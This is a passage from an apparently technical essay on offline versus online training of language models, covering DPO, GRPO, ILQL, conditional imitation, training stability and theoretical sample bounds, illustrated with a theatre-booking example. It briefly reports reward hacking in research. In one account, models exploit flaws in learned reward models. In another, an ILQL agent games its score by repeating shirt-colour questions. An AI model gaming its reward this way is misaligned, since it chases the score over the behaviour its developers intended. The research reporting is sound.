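| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500 and 23 on AlpacaEval. Switching from online DPO to GRPO, a quite different algorithm, changed the Math500 score by less than 1 point and the AlpacaEval score by about 4. In maths, samples up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones. On Arena-Hard, the $s=10$ model scored close to online DPO when an earlier GPT-4 was the judge (59.4 against 60.1), though it looks weak under the other judge.

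The helpfulness scores need some caution, because the reward model gave long replies higher scores and the online models learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when they chose which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval's score also corrects for it. The improvement did not extend to maths, where online training on general requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

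The offline model in this comparison had an advantage that the theatre's model wouldn't have. Its stored answers came from the Llama model it started as, so at first they closely matched its own behaviour. Chats by human clerks would match the theatre model's behaviour less closely.

Earlier work suggests that this matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a method closely related to DPO to train 770-million-parameter models on four human preference datasets. They used a much larger preference model in place of human judges. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online models generally did better than the offline ones. The best online model also beat the best offline model on all four datasets.

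Better stored data helped surprisingly little. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them offline. This model saw the same examples as the online one, but on most datasets it barely improved on ordinary offline training. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the later semi-online results. They also tried offline training on pairs written by the finished online model. These answers were much better, but training on them improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs that included the starting model's own answers worked better.

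They also found that the offline models were better than the online models at classifying answers but worse at generating them. As classifiers, the offline models picked the preferred stored answer 60% to 70% of the time, while the online models did so less than half the time. During offline training, the probability of the preferred stored answers fell sharply, so the gap in the DPO loss affects training in practice.

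One of their experiments tested imitation by replacing the loss with plain fine-tuning on the better answer of each pair, a form of filtered fine-tuning. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets shown, but this time the shuffled online data produced about the same results as the online run. For imitation, then, the benefit seems to come from the newer examples, whatever their order. Luo and colleagues' feedback labels also gained most of their accuracy in the online rounds.

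New samples don't always help. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit depends on how often the starting model already writes the best answers. Offline imitation can work well if it writes them fairly often. If they are rare, a stored set of its answers will contain few or none, but online training can approach them in stages, by making somewhat better answers common and then sampling from the updated model. Losses that make bad answers less likely, as DPO's does, helped in the same cases and added to the benefit of new samples. The theatre clerks already made the front-row offer a quarter of the time, so the case for new samples is weaker there than in hard mathematics.

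### Is judging easier than writing?

The results of these preference experiments are puzzling because sampling more text adds no information about what people prefer. A reward model scores the new answers instead of a person, and it learned from the same stored comparisons that offline DPO uses directly.

Swamy and colleagues proved that online training and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They then compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using the same data, starting model, loss and number of updates for both. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model chose the best and the worst. GPT-4o still preferred the online version's summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often, and the gap stayed about the same with less preference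 data.

Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that judging an output can be easier than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit and crosses no walls, but finding one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. If good summaries follow fairly simple rules, a reward model can learn those rules from limited data. Online training then searches only among policies that do well by a simple rule, while DPO has to find a good policy among all possible ones. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size.

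If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. With summaries of only two words, online training added about 1 point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts the words shared in order with a human-written summary, online training added nothing. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out.

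Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations predict them too. A two-word summary leaves little room to drift into unfamiliar text, and the starting model probably writes good ones fairly often. Tajwar and colleagues would expect offline training to be enough in that case. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human summaries of new posts, so its scores for those posts were probably inaccurate. Any theory would predict that online training should fail with a poor judge. The tests therefore support the weaker conclusion that new samples help when something can judge them reliably. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their hypothesis has the least evidence against it of the six they considered.

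The puzzle doesn't arise for checkable tasks. Comparing a new answer with the known solution shows whether the model's latest line of reasoning works, which is information that wasn't in the data. We therefore don't need a theory about simple rules to explain the advantage of online training in maths.

### The cost of asking again

In conversation, generating a new sample requires someone to reply to the model. The theatre could use its half-trained model with real customers, but it would lose sales while the model learned, and collecting thousands of chats would take weeks. Another language model could play the customer at much lower cost, but it would itself be a learned approximation of real customers, and the policy would learn to exploit its mistakes.

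Experience with reward models suggests how this could go wrong. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the reward signal became less accurate as the policy drifted from the stored answers, and further training eventually lowered the true quality. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its models exploited their flaws. For general helpfulness it had no alternative, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. A model could exploit a simulated customer who gives in too easily in the same way. For a theatre with good records and no trustworthy simulator, offline training may be the better choice even if online training would work better with real customers.

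New outputs are much easier to collect when the model interacts with software rather than people. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer, and programs check whether each task succeeded, so new attempts take computing time but don't bother anyone.

### Repeated imitation as reinforcement learning

Developers can use new samples without PPO or GRPO. They can have the model write, keep the successes, fine-tune on them and repeat. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even one such round is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. For any positive number, $x\ge 1+\log x$. Applying this to the ratio between the new policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\mu$, with rewards $R(\tau)$ of 0 or 1 for each trajectory $\tau$, gives

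$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}R(\tau)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[R(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\right]$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and maximising it makes the successful examples more probable. Filtered fine-tuning does this, so it raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides are equal when $\pi=\mu$, and the bound loosens as the policy moves away from its data. Collecting new samples resets $\mu$ to the current policy and makes the bound tight again.

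The theatre shows how much the resets can achieve. Suppose that after each round the new model talks to a fresh set of customers and the theatre keeps only the chats that ended in a booking. With unlimited chats and a perfect fit, the results would be:

| Rounds | Opens with "How many do you need?" | Offers the front row after "two" | Customers who book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the clerks) | 50% | 25% | 37% |
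| 1 | 32% | 75% | 52% |
| 2 | 35% | 96% | 57% |
| 4 | 52% | over 99% | 61% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99% | 70% |

The first round makes the question rarer, because the clerks had followed it up poorly. But it also improves what follows the question, so in the next set of chats the question leads to more bookings than "Sunday still has seats", and later rounds make it more common. Repeated imitation approaches the same 72% as the best-action Bellman equation without estimating values, but it needs a new set of customers for every round, while the Bellman equation needs none.

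Repeated imitation has often been the slower method. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training only on successes keeps the model close to its latest samples, so it must resample more often. In *Agent Q* (2024), filtered fine-tuning tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to examples that have become more likely under the current policy, and report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival weighting, had less success with Qin and Springenberg's. Their weighting raised one model's average on five maths tests only from 30.3 to 31.9, and did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests with two other models.

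Published accounts of leading models describe a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO alone, without fine-tuning it first, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek began with thousands of written examples, applied GRPO, fine-tuned on selected samples, and finished with a second stage of GRPO. Swamy and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 alongside R1 as a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own samples. *CUA-Master*, from November 2026, follows a similar order, using several rounds of fine-tuning on verified attempts and then online reinforcement learning to get past a plateau. The accounts of o1 and R1 date from early 2025, so they don't establish how developers train the leading models of late 2026.

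## Which methods train more stably

The first of the five conditions that Snell and colleagues set for a practical method was simple, stable and scalable training, and they credited conditional imitation and dataset-value learning with meeting it. "Stable" can mean at least four things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another:

- Training doesn't diverge. The estimates settle, and the policy doesn't suddenly get much worse.
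- Repeated runs give similar results when only the random seed changes, which affects things like the order of the examples.
- Results don't depend heavily on settings that the developer has to choose.
- The model doesn't drift into text that scores well and reads badly.

Offline imitation has a clear advantage on the first. On the other three, the ranking depends on when rewards arrive, which settings the developer varies, and how strongly the method optimizes for a high score.

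### Fixed and moving targets

In supervised training, the target at each step is the token a clerk wrote, and it stays the same throughout. Conditional imitation adds a label to the input and filtered fine-tuning drops some examples, but neither changes this target. The developer can also detect overfitting by measuring the loss on held-out chats. Snell and colleagues stopped fine-tuning when that loss rose above the training loss.

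FUDGE's predictor also has fixed targets, because it learns from the outcomes of finished texts. The target in a Bellman backup instead includes the network's own estimate of the next step's value, which changes as the network learns.

Learning values from a fixed dataset can diverge even when the network has only one parameter, $w$. Suppose the network gives a value of $w$ to a stored token and $2w$ to a possible next token that was never tried in the data. All rewards are zero, so both values should be zero. If $w$ starts at 1, a best-action backup with $\gamma=0.99$ sets the stored token's target to $0.99\times2=1.98$. Raising $w$ to 1.98 also raises the untried token's value to 3.96, so the next target is 3.92, and the values keep growing. If the data showed what followed the untried token, training would also push $2w$ towards zero, and this would outweigh the upward push. The divergence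 needs both a moving target and an action missing from the data.

To keep training stable, ILQL avoids untried tokens in its value updates and uses a slowly updated copy of the network to keep one set of targets from moving too fast. After each update, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network, so it takes about 138 updates to cover half the distance. The one-step method that Snell and colleagues tested also uses backups, but it averages over stored actions instead of taking the highest estimate. ψ-learning takes a soft maximum over the whole vocabulary. Snell and colleagues had to cut its learning rate to a tenth of the usual one and still found it "highly unstable to train".

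### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Even when the values don't diverge, small errors can add up because each backup includes the error in the next step's estimate. Park, Frans and colleagues measured this with a simulated combination lock in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). The lock has a fixed number of positions and two buttons. The correct button moves the agent forward one position, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and the agent loses one point for every step until the lock opens.

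One experiment compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 stored rewards before using an estimate. On a lock with 4,096 positions, ordinary Q-learning passes values back through about 4,096 backups, and the 64-reward version through about 64. If every backup added an error of 0.01, the totals would be about 41 and 0.64. Errors build up most near the start of the lock, where pressing the wrong button adds only about one extra step, so a modest error there can make the wrong button look better than the right one.

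As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 positions, the performance of ordinary Q-learning fell faster than that of the other version. Its value estimates were also much less accurate, but both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, so the training loss alone would not have revealed the problem. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

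Park and colleagues found similar limits on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion stored steps per task. Implicit Q-learning, the method behind ILQL, was among the standard methods that failed to solve all four. Another value-based method also fell short, even with networks of up to 591 million parameters. Backups over several steps improved results on many of the tasks.

The drawback of these longer backups is that they include whatever the people in the data did along the way. In the theatre example, a backup from the opening question "How many do you need?" to the end of the chat would include the clerks' later apologies. The question would get a value of 0.24, as it does with a dataset-value method, and the model would go back to opening with "Sunday".

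Imitation also gets harder on long tasks, because the right action can depend on a distant goal in complicated ways. Plain imitation failed completely on a task with eight cubes. A policy split into two parts, one to choose intermediate goals and one to reach them, had some successes. Only Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, made real progress on all four tasks. It trains both parts by imitation and chooses among intermediate goals with a value function for the behaviour policy, which makes it close to a dataset-value method.

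These tests used robots and a toy lock, so they don't show how long a conversation must be before the errors matter. The risk should be greater for methods that treat every token as a step, since long answers contain hundreds of tokens. Wordle, one of the tasks that Snell and colleagues used, has at most 30 letters per game, so their results are weak evidence about whether token-level backups stay stable over long answers.

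### Predicting values by classification

Value networks are usually trained with squared error. A target that is 10 away from the estimate produces a gradient ten times as large as one that is 1 away, so a few bad targets can dominate an update. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaced this loss with the cross-entropy loss that language models already use.

The network divides the range of possible returns into intervals and gives each one a probability. Its predicted value is the probability-weighted average of the interval centres. With centres 0.1 apart, a target of 0.72 can become a probability of 0.8 at the centre 0.7 and 0.2 at the centre 0.8, which preserves the average exactly. The preferred version, HL-Gauss, spreads the probability over about six neighbouring intervals, so a small change in the target causes only a small change in the probabilities the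 network has to learn. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient on each of the network's raw outputs is at most 1 in magnitude, however wrong the target is.

Switching to classification improved results on Wordle by 40%, on robot manipulation with transformers by 67%, and on Atari games by 30% or more. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and changing targets. However, the targets still come from the network's own estimates, so they keep changing during training, and errors can still build up over long tasks.

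Hong and colleagues drew on this work in designing Q-SFT, which also uses cross-entropy but needs no new output layer for the intervals. Its weights still come from Bellman backups, so its targets also change during training.

### Collapse in online training

Online methods collect new samples, which can correct mistaken values, but the model then produces its own training data, so a fault in the sampling can affect each later round. One such fault arises because developers usually sample text with a program built for speed and update the model with another. The two programs order their calculations differently, and because computers round numbers, the order can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in two different orders can give answers that differ in the last digit. The two programs therefore give slightly different token probabilities from the same weights.

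*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether these differences alone can make a training run fail. The researchers built VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's, and compared it with vLLM, a fast and widely used sampling program. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with REINFORCE, a simple online method that uses each batch for a single update. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

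They also trained a smaller Qwen model with GRPO. This method compares each token's current probability with its earlier one, which can come from either program:

| Sampling program | Source of the earlier probability | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Same in both programs | Stayed near 0.93 |
| vLLM | Training program | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero |
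| vLLM | Sampling program | Fell to about 0.4 |

Runs with two more random seeds led to the same conclusion. The measured KL divergence between the old and new policies, the usual warning sign, was unreliable. In the run whose reward eventually fell to zero, it stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

Most tokens in these runs had nearly equal probabilities in both programs, so the damage may come from rare exceptions. The *LongCat-Next* model report (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and as low as 0.01 in the training program, a 40-fold difference. PPO's clipping can't detect this difference if the training program supplies both probabilities in the clipped ratio, because the ratio then starts at exactly 1. One or a few such tokens were often enough to trigger a collapse, in which the model spread its probability over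 more and more tokens. Some remedies delayed the collapse by only a few steps, while strict filtering kept the affected samples out of training.

VeXact's developers got close to its results with vLLM by combining two corrections. One multiplies each token's loss term by the training program's probability for that token divided by the sampler's, up to a cap. In the LongCat example, the multiplier would be 0.025. The other discards any answer whose total mismatch is too large. Both need thresholds, which are hard to choose without an exact reference, and discarding answers can waste useful examples. VeXact doesn't need these thresholds, but it is somewhat slower.

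*Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch between the sampling and training programs changes during training, so a fixed correction may not suit the whole run. It instead halved the learning rate at intervals until it reached a set minimum, which kept the mismatch at a safe level. Offline training largely avoids the problem. The two programs may still differ when the finished model generates text, but this doesn't affect the weights.

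A policy can also collapse by losing variety. Each update makes successful answers more likely, so later batches contain fewer alternatives. Clipping can add to this effect. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the incentive to raise a good token's probability stops at 96% if it starts at 80%, but at 1.2% if it starts at 1%. A higher upper limit would allow larger increases for rare tokens.

#### When labels praise brevity

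Conditional imitation can become unstable in the same way when it is trained online. In Luo and colleagues' online rounds, some of the feedback that the model requested praised concise answers. Short answers received this praise, and training then made short answers more likely under that label, so the average length kept falling from round to round. The loss also became erratic. When the researchers removed feedback about length from the requests, the answers grew steadily longer instead.

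They report this collapse only for the online stage. In offline training, a label that praises brevity can only teach the model how long the concise answers in the data were. In online training, the standard for each round comes from the model's latest answers. Luo and colleagues also point out that cross-entropy training on a model's own answers amounts to a policy gradient (the type of update that PPO and GRPO use) that gives every answer an advantage of 1. Conditional imitation is therefore stable largely because its data is fixed.

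### Variation between runs

Snell and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so their results can't show how much a method's score depends on the random seed. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) reports five training runs of each method on simulated walking and running tasks. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

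| When rewards arrive | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 77.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.5 | 38.7 ± 6.6 |
| Only at the end | 76.6 ± 1.0 | 40.8 ± 7.9 | 38.7 ± 6.6 |

Plain imitation ignores rewards, so its result is the same in both rows. That result varies widely, so a loss with fixed targets doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. The imitation model was a simpler kind of network with about a tenth of Decision Transformer's parameters, which may explain part of the difference between them.

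CQL was the most consistent of the three methods when rewards came at every step and the least consistent when they came only at the end. Rewards in language tasks usually come at the end, so methods that use return labels should be more consistent there than methods that use backups.

Data quality mattered too. CQL needed only about the best 5% of one dataset to reach its highest score, while Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse examples sometimes lowered CQL's score but never lowered Decision Transformer's. When Bhargava and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of random behaviour, the performance of both methods fell by less than 10% on average, but CQL's success rate fell by nearly 100% on one robot task and almost doubled on another.

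They also used human demonstrations of robot tasks. As the average demonstration lengthened from 105 steps to 269, success rates changed as follows:

| Demonstrations | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, from an expert | 83.1% | 45.6% | 91.3% |
| Longest, from the least skilled group | 52.4% | 5.8% | 59.5% |

All three methods got worse, and CQL lost the largest share of its success. The longer demonstrations also came from less skilled people, so this comparison can't separate the effects of length and quality.

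CQL was the most robust method when Bhargava and colleagues added strong random disturbances to the actions of agents trained on lower-quality data. With better data and milder disturbances, the three methods lost similar amounts of performance. The researchers added the disturbances only after training, so the test doesn't cover cases where lucky outcomes in the training data earn good labels. All the agents were small, with fewer than 2.1 million parameters, and none worked with language.

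### Sensitivity to settings

Snell and colleagues measured sensitivity on a task in which a model asks questions about an image it can't see. It loses one point for each turn until another program can pick out the image well enough, and two points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no". For each method, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores across all the settings they tried. Their appendix shows that the settings were quite different from one method to the next:

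| Method | Settings varied | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 4 guidance strengths ($\lambda$) | 0.35 |
| ILQL | 3 expectile weights, 4 guidance strengths | 0.46 |
| ψ-learning | 3 reward scales, 4 guidance strengths | 0.60 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 3 cut-offs for the best data | 0.72 |
| CHAI | 3 conservative weights, 3 numbers of candidate replies | 1.11 |
| Decision Transformer | 12 requested returns | 1.15 |
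| CQL | 3 conservative weights, 4 guidance strengths | 1.98 |
| ILQL values with weighted imitation | 3 weighting strengths | 2.82 |

The table shows a larger spread for Decision Transformer, the conditional imitation method, than for ILQL, but this spread of 1.15 doesn't measure training stability because the researchers varied only the return they requested after training. Decision Transformer scored −10.57 when they requested −11 and −6.70 when they requested 0, the best possible return. The model is meant to score lower when a lower return is requested, and a developer who wants good results would always request 0. Without the two highest requests, the spread falls to about 0.33. However, the model followed most requests poorly, still scoring −10.30 when the researchers requested −5.

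Most of CQL's spread comes from changing its conservative weight, which holds down the values of untried tokens, from 0.1 to 10. With the weight at 1.0, CQL's scores stayed between −7.32 and −7.84. ILQL also has a conservative weight, but Snell and colleagues did not vary it in the comparison, so ILQL's figure does not include its effect. They say that the weight usually matters little, though they chose very different values for different tasks.

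The one-step method and ILQL are easier to compare because both have results for the same four guidance strengths. ILQL's spread is between 0.41 and 0.45 when its expectile weight is held fixed, compared with 0.35 for the one-step method. The extra rounds of improvement therefore made ILQL only slightly more sensitive on this task. For versions that scored whole utterances, the spread was 0.21 for the one-step method and 0.51 for ILQL.

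A small spread can also mean that a method did badly at every setting. ψ-learning never scored above −10.05, about the level of plain fine-tuning. Supervised training still requires choosing settings. For example, filtered fine-tuning scored −7.48 when it kept the best 10% of the data and −9.10 when it kept the best 30%.

Scores varied most with weighted imitation. Its weights grow exponentially, so an example with an advantage of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with an advantage of 0 when the weighting strength is 4, and nearly 3,000 times as much when it is 8. The score fell from −5.96 at a strength of 4 to −11.75 at 8. ILQL avoids this weighting by applying its values during generation, so a poor choice of guidance strength can be corrected without retraining.

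Settings that work well on one task may fail on another. On the image task, ILQL got its best score by ignoring the language model and always picking the token with the highest Q-value. On Wordle, both ILQL and the one-step method lost every game with this rule. A likely reason is that Snell and colleagues used a very small conservative weight for Wordle, which did little to hold down the values of untried letters. They could find such failures by testing each setting in a simulator, but the theatre would have to test on real customers or trust a setting that worked elsewhere.

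### High scores and bad text

Some of the highest-scoring policies wrote undesirable text. To avoid questions with short, uninformative answers, one ILQL agent on a stricter version of the image task asked about the colour of some people's shirts and then their trousers, then repeated both questions, and got the answer "black" each time. Automatic measures of language quality did little to reveal the problem because they compared the questions with ones people had asked, and each question was normal on its own.

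A high guidance strength made this kind of drift worse for both value methods on Reddit comments. Snell and colleagues asked 41 people to judge ILQL's replies at strengths of 4 and 32. They rated 4 of 164 replies as toxic at the lower strength and none at the higher. But when they compared sets of five replies, they judged the lower-strength set more varied in 282 of 289 cases. At similar strengths, ILQL generally kept its language closer to human replies than the one-step method did, so the additional rounds of improvement didn't cause the problem.

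Offline conditional imitation has less room to drift in this way. It has no guidance strength to increase, and the best label steers the model toward text like the best-scoring examples in the data. But if the scorer gave high marks to bad text, the model would learn to write bad text too.

Online training optimizes against the scorer for as long as it runs, but the form of the update may still affect how much the model exploits it. Luo and colleagues found that the online version of feedback labels matched GRPO's accuracy in mathematics but earned lower scores from GPT-5-nano, which reviewed both. They take this as a sign that their method exploits the reviewer less. The lower scores could also reflect real faults in the writing, and the experiment included no human ratings to settle the question.

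## Whether a method can combine parts of different examples

Snell and colleagues wrote that conditional imitation and dataset-value learning lack temporal compositionality. Their objection was that these methods could learn mediocre policies even if training went perfectly. Temporal compositionality covers both finding a rare good way to continue a text and joining parts of separate examples, two abilities that are easy to confuse. Conditional imitation, in particular, also learns to imitate choices that were followed by a high reward even when the reward was due to luck.

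### Three small cases

Three cases with invented scores show how the methods differ. In each, the method has learned its data perfectly and always takes the option it rates highest. For conditional imitation, the target score is the highest that any stored example obtained from the same starting point.

Snell and colleagues use film reviews to illustrate how good endings can be rare. Suppose half of the stored reviews begin "The movie was" and always score 6. The other half begin "The movie wasn't". Of these, 90% are hostile and score 0, while the other 10% end up praising the film highly and score 10.

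Reviews that begin "The movie wasn't" average 1, so a dataset-value method begins with "The movie was" and scores 6. Full reinforcement learning scores 10 because a best-action backup values the opening "The movie wasn't" by its best ending, which scores 10. Conditional imitation also scores 10, because the label selects both the right opening and the right ending. The example supports Snell and colleagues' criticism of dataset-value methods but not their criticism of conditional imitation. Filtered fine-tuning also scores 10 if it keeps only the top-scoring 5% of reviews. If it keeps the top 10%, half of its training set scores 6, and the model averages 8.

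Now suppose the agent doesn't control the ending. It can give a safe reply that always earns 6, or take a gamble that earns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, depending on what the customer does. Each option appears in half of the stored examples, so the scores occur in the same proportions as in the film reviews. Only gambles earned 10, so conditional imitation with a target score of 10 always gambles and averages 1. Plain imitation, which copies the proportions in the data, averages 3.5. Both kinds of value method average over the customer's behaviour, so they rate the gamble at 1 and choose the safe reply, which earns 6.

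For joining, Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, use a maze in which stored routes cross. A small version has three kinds of route:

- A–F, which occurs once and pays 0.5
- A–E–B, which occurs three times and pays 0
- C–E–D, which occurs once and pays 1

The best route from A goes to E and then D, but no stored route does this. Conditional imitation chooses F, because 0.5 is the best return that any stored route from A obtained. A dataset-value method also chooses F, because most stored routes through E ended at B. A best-action backup gives E a value of 1, because D can be reached from there, and passes that value back to A.

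| Average earned | Film review | Gamble | Maze, from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| Conditional imitation | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dataset values | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Full backups | 10 | 6 | 1 |

The maze result for dataset values depends on how often each route appears in the data. If A–E–B had occurred once and C–E–D three times, the average reward for routes through E would have been 0.75. A one-step method that learns values through averaging backups, like Snell and colleagues', would then go from A to E and on to D. But a method that uses a predictor trained on the outcomes of whole examples, like FUDGE, would still go to F, because the only route from A to E had a reward of zero. So averaging backups can join examples, but they may join the wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their maze.

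These two ways of learning averages give different results because the people who came from A chose differently at E from those who came from C. If everyone had chosen at E regardless of where they came from, some routes would have gone from A to D, given enough data. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) show in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that when several policies produce the data, some starts and goals may never occur together in a single example, however much data the developer collects. They also point out that researchers use "stitching" for three different things: making better use of a few good examples by recombining them; improving a policy over several rounds, which the film review needs; and connecting places that no single example connects, which the maze needs.

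### When the state is the whole text

In the maze, both routes pass through the same point, E. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so the routes would reach two different states, A–E and C–E. The text A–E has only led to B, so a program that stored a separate value for every text would give A–E a value of 0 and go to F, even with best-action backups.

Full reinforcement learning can therefore join parts of different texts only if the value network treats A–E and C–E alike, which the Bellman equation does not ensure. Levine's technical-support example also depends on the network treating similar texts alike. A network could also wrongly treat different situations as similar. If two theatre customers write the same messages for different hidden reasons, a continuation that worked for one may fail with the other.

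The film-review example doesn't have this problem, because all the reviews that begin "The movie wasn't" are identical up to that point. The theatre example doesn't have it either, because all the customers who answered "two" reached the same text. Full reinforcement learning does better in the theatre example by finding a good continuation that most clerks missed, without joining parts of different examples. The same is true of the artificial Wordle test that Snell and colleagues built on the film-review pattern. In real data, though, long texts rarely share more than their first few words, so a network has to generalise even to estimate these averages.

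Most research on combining parts of different examples uses mazes, robot simulations and games, where researchers can check whether a complete route is already in the data. None of the experiments below tests a language model.

Whether a model sees its history also matters for conditional imitation. In the small maze, a model that sees only its current position could reach D if the user requested a return of 0 at A and a return of 1 at E, but the user would already have to know the route to make those requests. The same requests fail for a model that reads its whole history, as Decision Transformer does, because no stored route that began A–E earned a return of 1. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and then tests it with a simulated point that must move around a wall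 to reach a goal.

Some of the stored routes led upwards from the start, and others led from the left side to the goal. A conditional model that saw only the current position did almost as well as the value-based methods. Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept following the upward routes to the top of the area. The researchers then added routes that went right from the start, which made the most common first move a bad one. The position-only model now failed too, since it had succeeded earlier by copying a common first move that happened to be useful. One of the value-based methods also struggled with the extra routes, so using backups did not guarantee success.

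### When asking for a high return is enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove when conditional imitation finds the best policy. Let $H$ be the number of steps and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The proof needs three conditions:

1. From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. At each step, the chance of an unexpected reward or next state is at most $\epsilon$.
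3. The program subtracts each reward from the request as the agent earns it.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the average return then falls short of the requested one by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

For example, suppose a task has 20 steps and the requested return occurs in 5% of the data. If each step has a 0.01% chance of an unexpected outcome, the shortfall is at most 0.88 out of a possible 20. If the chance is 1%, the limit rises to 88, which is above the maximum possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

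Conditional imitation is optimal when $\epsilon$ is zero and the best achievable return occurs in the data. The film review meets both conditions. The maze fails because no stored route from A earned 1, and the gamble fails because its $\epsilon$ isn't zero. $\epsilon$ can be zero in a task with a single reply if the scoring isn't random, but not in a conversation.

Requesting a different score sometimes helps, as in the gamble, where a request for 6 produces the safe reply. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which no request works. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time, but people chose it in only 10% of the examples. A bad action succeeds 10% of the time, and people chose it in the other 90%. Successes with the good action then make up 9% of all examples, and so do successes with the bad action. A model asked for success therefore chooses each action half of the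 time and succeeds 50% of the time, while a value method always chooses the good action and succeeds 90% of the time. Requesting failure, the only other label, leads to even worse choices.

#### How many examples it takes

Even without randomness, conditional imitation may need far more data than a method that uses backups. Suppose a perfect answer requires ten good choices in a row and people make each one a tenth of the time. Only one example in ten billion will contain all ten. A method that uses backups can learn about each choice from a different example, provided the examples pass through the same states. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with $H$ steps in which conditional imitation needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ examples to beat the behaviour policy, or ten billion for 20 steps.

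One test used training data from an agent that moved at random, with a drift towards the top right, through an area with a goal in the middle. In the hardest version, the agent lost one unit of reward for every step it spent in a ring around the goal. On most routes that reached the goal, it spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few if any routes had a positive return. The conditional methods never learned to earn a positive return from this data. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, although implicit Q-learning still did better.

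The advantage of backups in these tasks depends on rewards at intermediate steps, but language data usually contain only a final score. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that offline reinforcement learning can still work if the final score is the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps, but its error bound grows by an extra factor of $H$, the number of steps. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, a 20-step task needs roughly 400 times as many examples for the same accuracy as it would with per-step rewards. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this extra factor in general.

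Ren and Xie prove a much worse result for tasks that succeed only if every step is right. Any offline method may need on the order of $2^H$ examples for such a task, where $H$ is the number of steps. Suppose each line of a 20-line proof has one right and one wrong option, and the stored attempts chose at random. About one attempt in a million succeeds, and a failed attempt doesn't show which line was wrong. Backups can't combine good steps from different attempts if the data doesn't show which steps are good.

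A developer could avoid the hidden rewards by treating the whole text so far as the state, since the final score then depends only on the last state and action. But almost no two examples would share a state, so combining parts of different examples would again depend entirely on how the network generalises.

### Separating skill from luck

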